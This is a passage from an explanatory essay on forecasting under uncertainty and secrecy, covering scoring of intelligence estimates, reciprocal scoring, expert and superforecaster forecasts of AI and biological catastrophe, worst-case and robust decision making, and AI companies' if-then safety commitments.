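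Overconfidence also seems fairly easy to reduce. Friedman showed some of the officials a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. These officials spent an average of two minutes on it and made significantly better judgments than those who hadn't seen it.

American agencies could give their analysts such feedback regularly, but they don't systematically score the analysts' estimates. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser reject the argument that scoring would be impossible or unwise. Friedman reports that the agencies have resisted scoring partly because they fear it would expose analysts to excessive criticism.

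Secrecy is a weaker excuse for not publishing accuracy, because an agency's average Brier score over 200 forecasts would reveal almost nothing about any one of them. A score for a single forecast would reveal more. If the agency announced a score of 0.04 for a forecast of 80%, anyone could work out that the event had happened.

### What vague words cost

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. The invasion failed within days.

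Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts lose through such wording. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts by Good Judgment Project volunteers on 380 questions and rounded them to match common ways of expressing uncertainty. For example, with three levels of confidence, they changed every forecast above 67% to 83%. They then calculated how much the average error grew.

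| Rounded to match | Increase in error, all forecasters | Increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven likelihood terms US agencies now use | 0.7% | 6% |
| Three levels of confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Two categories, as in "we judge" | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases in error are so high partly because their original errors were tiny and a few questions raised the average. On the median question, using three levels of confidence increased their error by 55%. Even so, vague wording harmed the best forecasts most.

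The seven terms, part of the wording rules that followed the Iraq failure, lost little accuracy. But for catastrophes they are worse than the table suggests. The lowest term covers 1% to 5%, so a reader would take it to mean about 3%. If the real chance is 0.1%, the reader overestimates the expected damage thirtyfold. This error would barely affect the Brier score, because both probabilities are close to zero and the event will probably not happen.

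The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the study doesn't show that such precision is useful for events decades away. A forecaster probably can't tell a 3.7% chance from a 3.5% chance for the year 2100. But the difference between 0.1% and 3% can determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

### Scoring forecasts without an answer

Calibration and Brier scores require known outcomes. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions whose outcomes may never be known. Organizers put skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median, the middle forecast when that group's forecasts are put in order.

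Suppose the question is whether a state has a secret weapons program, and the other group's median is 12%. If the penalty is the square of the difference in percentage points, a forecaster who predicted 10% gets a penalty of 4, and one who predicted 30% gets 324. The organizers can calculate these penalties without knowing whether the program exists. Because the forecasters can't ask the other group, they usually do best by working out what careful people would conclude from the evidence, which is close to making an honest forecast.

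Karger and his colleagues first tried the method on questions with known answers. People rewarded for predicting others' forecasts were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right. They then used the method to estimate how different lockdown policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, but nobody could check those estimates.

However, reciprocal scoring also rewards people for sharing a mistake. In October 2002 most experts believed that Iraq had chemical weapons. A forecaster who privately put the chance at 40%, but correctly expected the other group's median to be 90%, would have earned a perfect score by predicting 90%. Predicting 40% would have brought a penalty of 2,500, although it was much closer to the truth.

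Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that others lack. An engineer who had worked in a secret laboratory would score best by ignoring what they learned there and predicting what outsiders would say. The method is therefore a reasonable way to find out what informed outsiders think, but it works poorly for learning what only insiders know.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast various catastrophes, argued about them in teams and revised their forecasts. For questions about years after 2030, the institute also asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded them for the accuracy of those predictions.

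Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares all participants with the fifth who did best at reciprocal scoring.

| Median forecast for 2100 | All superforecasters | All AI experts | Best-scoring superforecasters | Best-scoring AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% | 1.8% | 3% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.24% |

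People who were better at predicting others' forecasts were less worried about AI. If people with that skill also tend to make more accurate forecasts, the lower estimates of AI risk deserve more weight. Hadshar says there is evidence that they do for short-term forecasts, but that nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts decades ahead.

The comparison has other problems. The best-scoring group of AI experts had only five members. The superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts before, so they may have already known each other's views.

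Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. The risk forecasts depended partly on how fast AI would advance. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070.

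### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey, from May and June 2026. Forecasters gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated event or capability is real. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

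| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the median expert's figure for 2100 is below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The institute asked different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

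The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance overall by that date.

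Another question was whether the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. The US order restricting foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models came two days after the survey closed, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who saw only that the question was still open might wrongly conclude that no government had acted.

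A forecast of what experts will say can be mistaken for a forecast of what will happen, as it was in the panel's first report. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that an expert who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid. The institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, according to a comment on the announcement.

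Repeated surveys allow one check on forecasts even when the outcome is unknown. Well-calibrated forecasters will change their minds as evidence comes in, but nobody should be able to predict the direction. If a panel's estimates rise in survey after survey, the early ones were probably too low. The panel has only just started to produce such evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth survey was the first in which the panel updated an earlier forecast.

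### Assuming the capability exists

Conditional forecasts are especially useful for secret technologies because forecasters can estimate how dangerous a capability would be without knowing whether anyone has it. The Forecasting Research Institute used them in a study of biological risk published in July 2025, which asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000 people.

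The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. When asked to assume that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, the median expert raised the estimate to 1.5%. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. With two safeguards, mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger protections on AI models, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

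Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. They gave their forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, and by April 2025 tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it.

This early arrival makes the 1.5% harder to interpret. An expert who imagined the capability arriving in 2032 may also have imagined many other advances by then, and the estimate may partly reflect those. If so, 1.5% was too high for 2025. But people who underestimated AI so badly may also have underestimated how much it could help an attacker.

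Five years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence about whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of seeing none in that time is 98.5% at the lower rate and still 93% at the higher one.

An outside forecaster who doesn't know whether a secret capability exists can estimate the risk with and without it, then average the two estimates, weighted by the probability that it exists. If there is a 30% chance that a secret model has a capability that raises the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, the overall risk is 0.3 × 1.5% + 0.7 × 0.3%, or 0.66%. A government could also have outside experts publish the two conditional estimates. Officials with security clearances could then combine these with what they know about the secret model, without revealing it.

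### Planning for the worst

Officials who can't find out whether a threat is real sometimes act as if it were. The journalist Ron Suskind reports that in November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty in its response. A government that did this for 100 threats, each with a 1% chance of being real, should expect to respond to about 99 that aren't real.

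False alarms can do harm. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that the chances were "even" that Iraq's biological weapons program included smallpox. That December President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers. Only about 40,000 volunteered, and some of those vaccinated developed heart inflammation. Investigators later found no direct evidence that Iraq had the virus.

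Worst-case planning can also speed up an arms race, as Soviet suspicions about American biological weapons may have done. If American and Chinese officials each assume the other has a decisive secret AI project, both may rush and take less care over safety.

But preparing for something unlikely isn't always wasteful. The American government also paid for a safer smallpox vaccine in case of an attack. No attack came, but in 2022 doctors used the vaccine against an outbreak of mpox, a related disease.

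### Measures that work either way

Robust decision making is a method for finding measures of this kind. Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND, an American research organization, developed it for problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities. Planners list possible measures and use a computer to test each one against hundreds or thousands of imagined futures. They look for measures that do fairly well in most futures, identify the futures where those measures fail, and try to fix the weaknesses. The US Bureau of Reclamation, for example, used the method to plan water supplies from the Colorado River.

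Planners may not need an exact probability, as a small example shows. Suppose a government fears that a secret AI model could help someone start an epidemic. The government could choose to do nothing, improve its general defenses against disease, or take emergency measures such as closing many laboratories. The costs below are invented figures in billions of dollars, and they include the expected damage from an attack.

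| Measure | Cost if the capability doesn't exist | Cost if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Improve general defenses | 5 | 40 |
| Take emergency measures | 50 | 25 |

A government that assumed the worst would choose the emergency measures, which cost the least if the capability exists. General defenses never turn out to be the cheapest option, but they cost at most $15 billion more than the cheapest one. Doing nothing could cost $75 billion more, and the emergency measures $50 billion more.

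General defenses also have the lowest expected cost if the chance that the capability exists is between about 8% and 75%. A forecaster who says 15% and one who says 60% can therefore agree on what to do. The move to post-quantum encryption is a similar hedge, since organizations need it against future quantum computers regardless of what the AI companies discovered in 2026.

Below 8%, however, doing nothing would be cheapest in this example, so the probability still matters. The answer also depends on which measures and futures the planners thought of. There is also little proof that such planning leads to better outcomes. fp21 found little evidence that scenario planning works, mainly because its practitioners have shown little interest in testing it. Robust decision making is more mathematical than most scenario planning, but it is just as hard to find out what would have happened without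 it.

### Commitments with a trigger

A government or company can also decide in advance what it will do if a capability appears. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes "if-then commitments," in which an AI company promises to delay development or release if a model has a certain dangerous capability and certain safeguards aren't in place. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed plans of this sort.

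Karnofsky proposes reserving triggers for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon, carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, and would be hard to guard against. If a safeguard is cheap and quick, a company should adopt it as soon as the danger seems at all plausible.

The biological forecasts show the advantage of planning around a test result instead of a date. Most of the experts didn't expect the capability by 2030, but a company that prepared safeguards for that year would have been at least five years late. A company that had promised to act when a model passed the test would have acted in 2025. But safeguards can take years to develop, so it would also have had to start work well before a model passed.

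Companies usually test models with tasks much easier than those that would make them dangerous. It is reassuring when a model fails an easy task, but a pass says little about whether the model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to design "limit evals", the hardest tests they could run in practice. A model that passed might still not be dangerous in the real world, but the company would have no harder practical test to show this, so it should assume the model could be dangerous.

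Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. The company hadn't established that the model had crossed its danger threshold, but could no longer rule this out. Acting on a danger because it can't be ruled out resembles worst-case planning, but it is easier to justify when the safeguards are moderate and the company can relax them later.

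Triggers are much less useful when the secret belongs to someone else. A government can't test a model in a rival state's laboratory the way a company can test its own, so it would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden change in the rival's security rules. Suppose the government initially puts the chance that the rival has the capability at 5%, and such a sign appears in 90% of cases where a rival has it and 10% of cases where it doesn't. Seeing the sign would raise that chance to only 32%. That would be a good reason to speed up defensive work that the government already needs, but a very poor reason to attack the laboratory.
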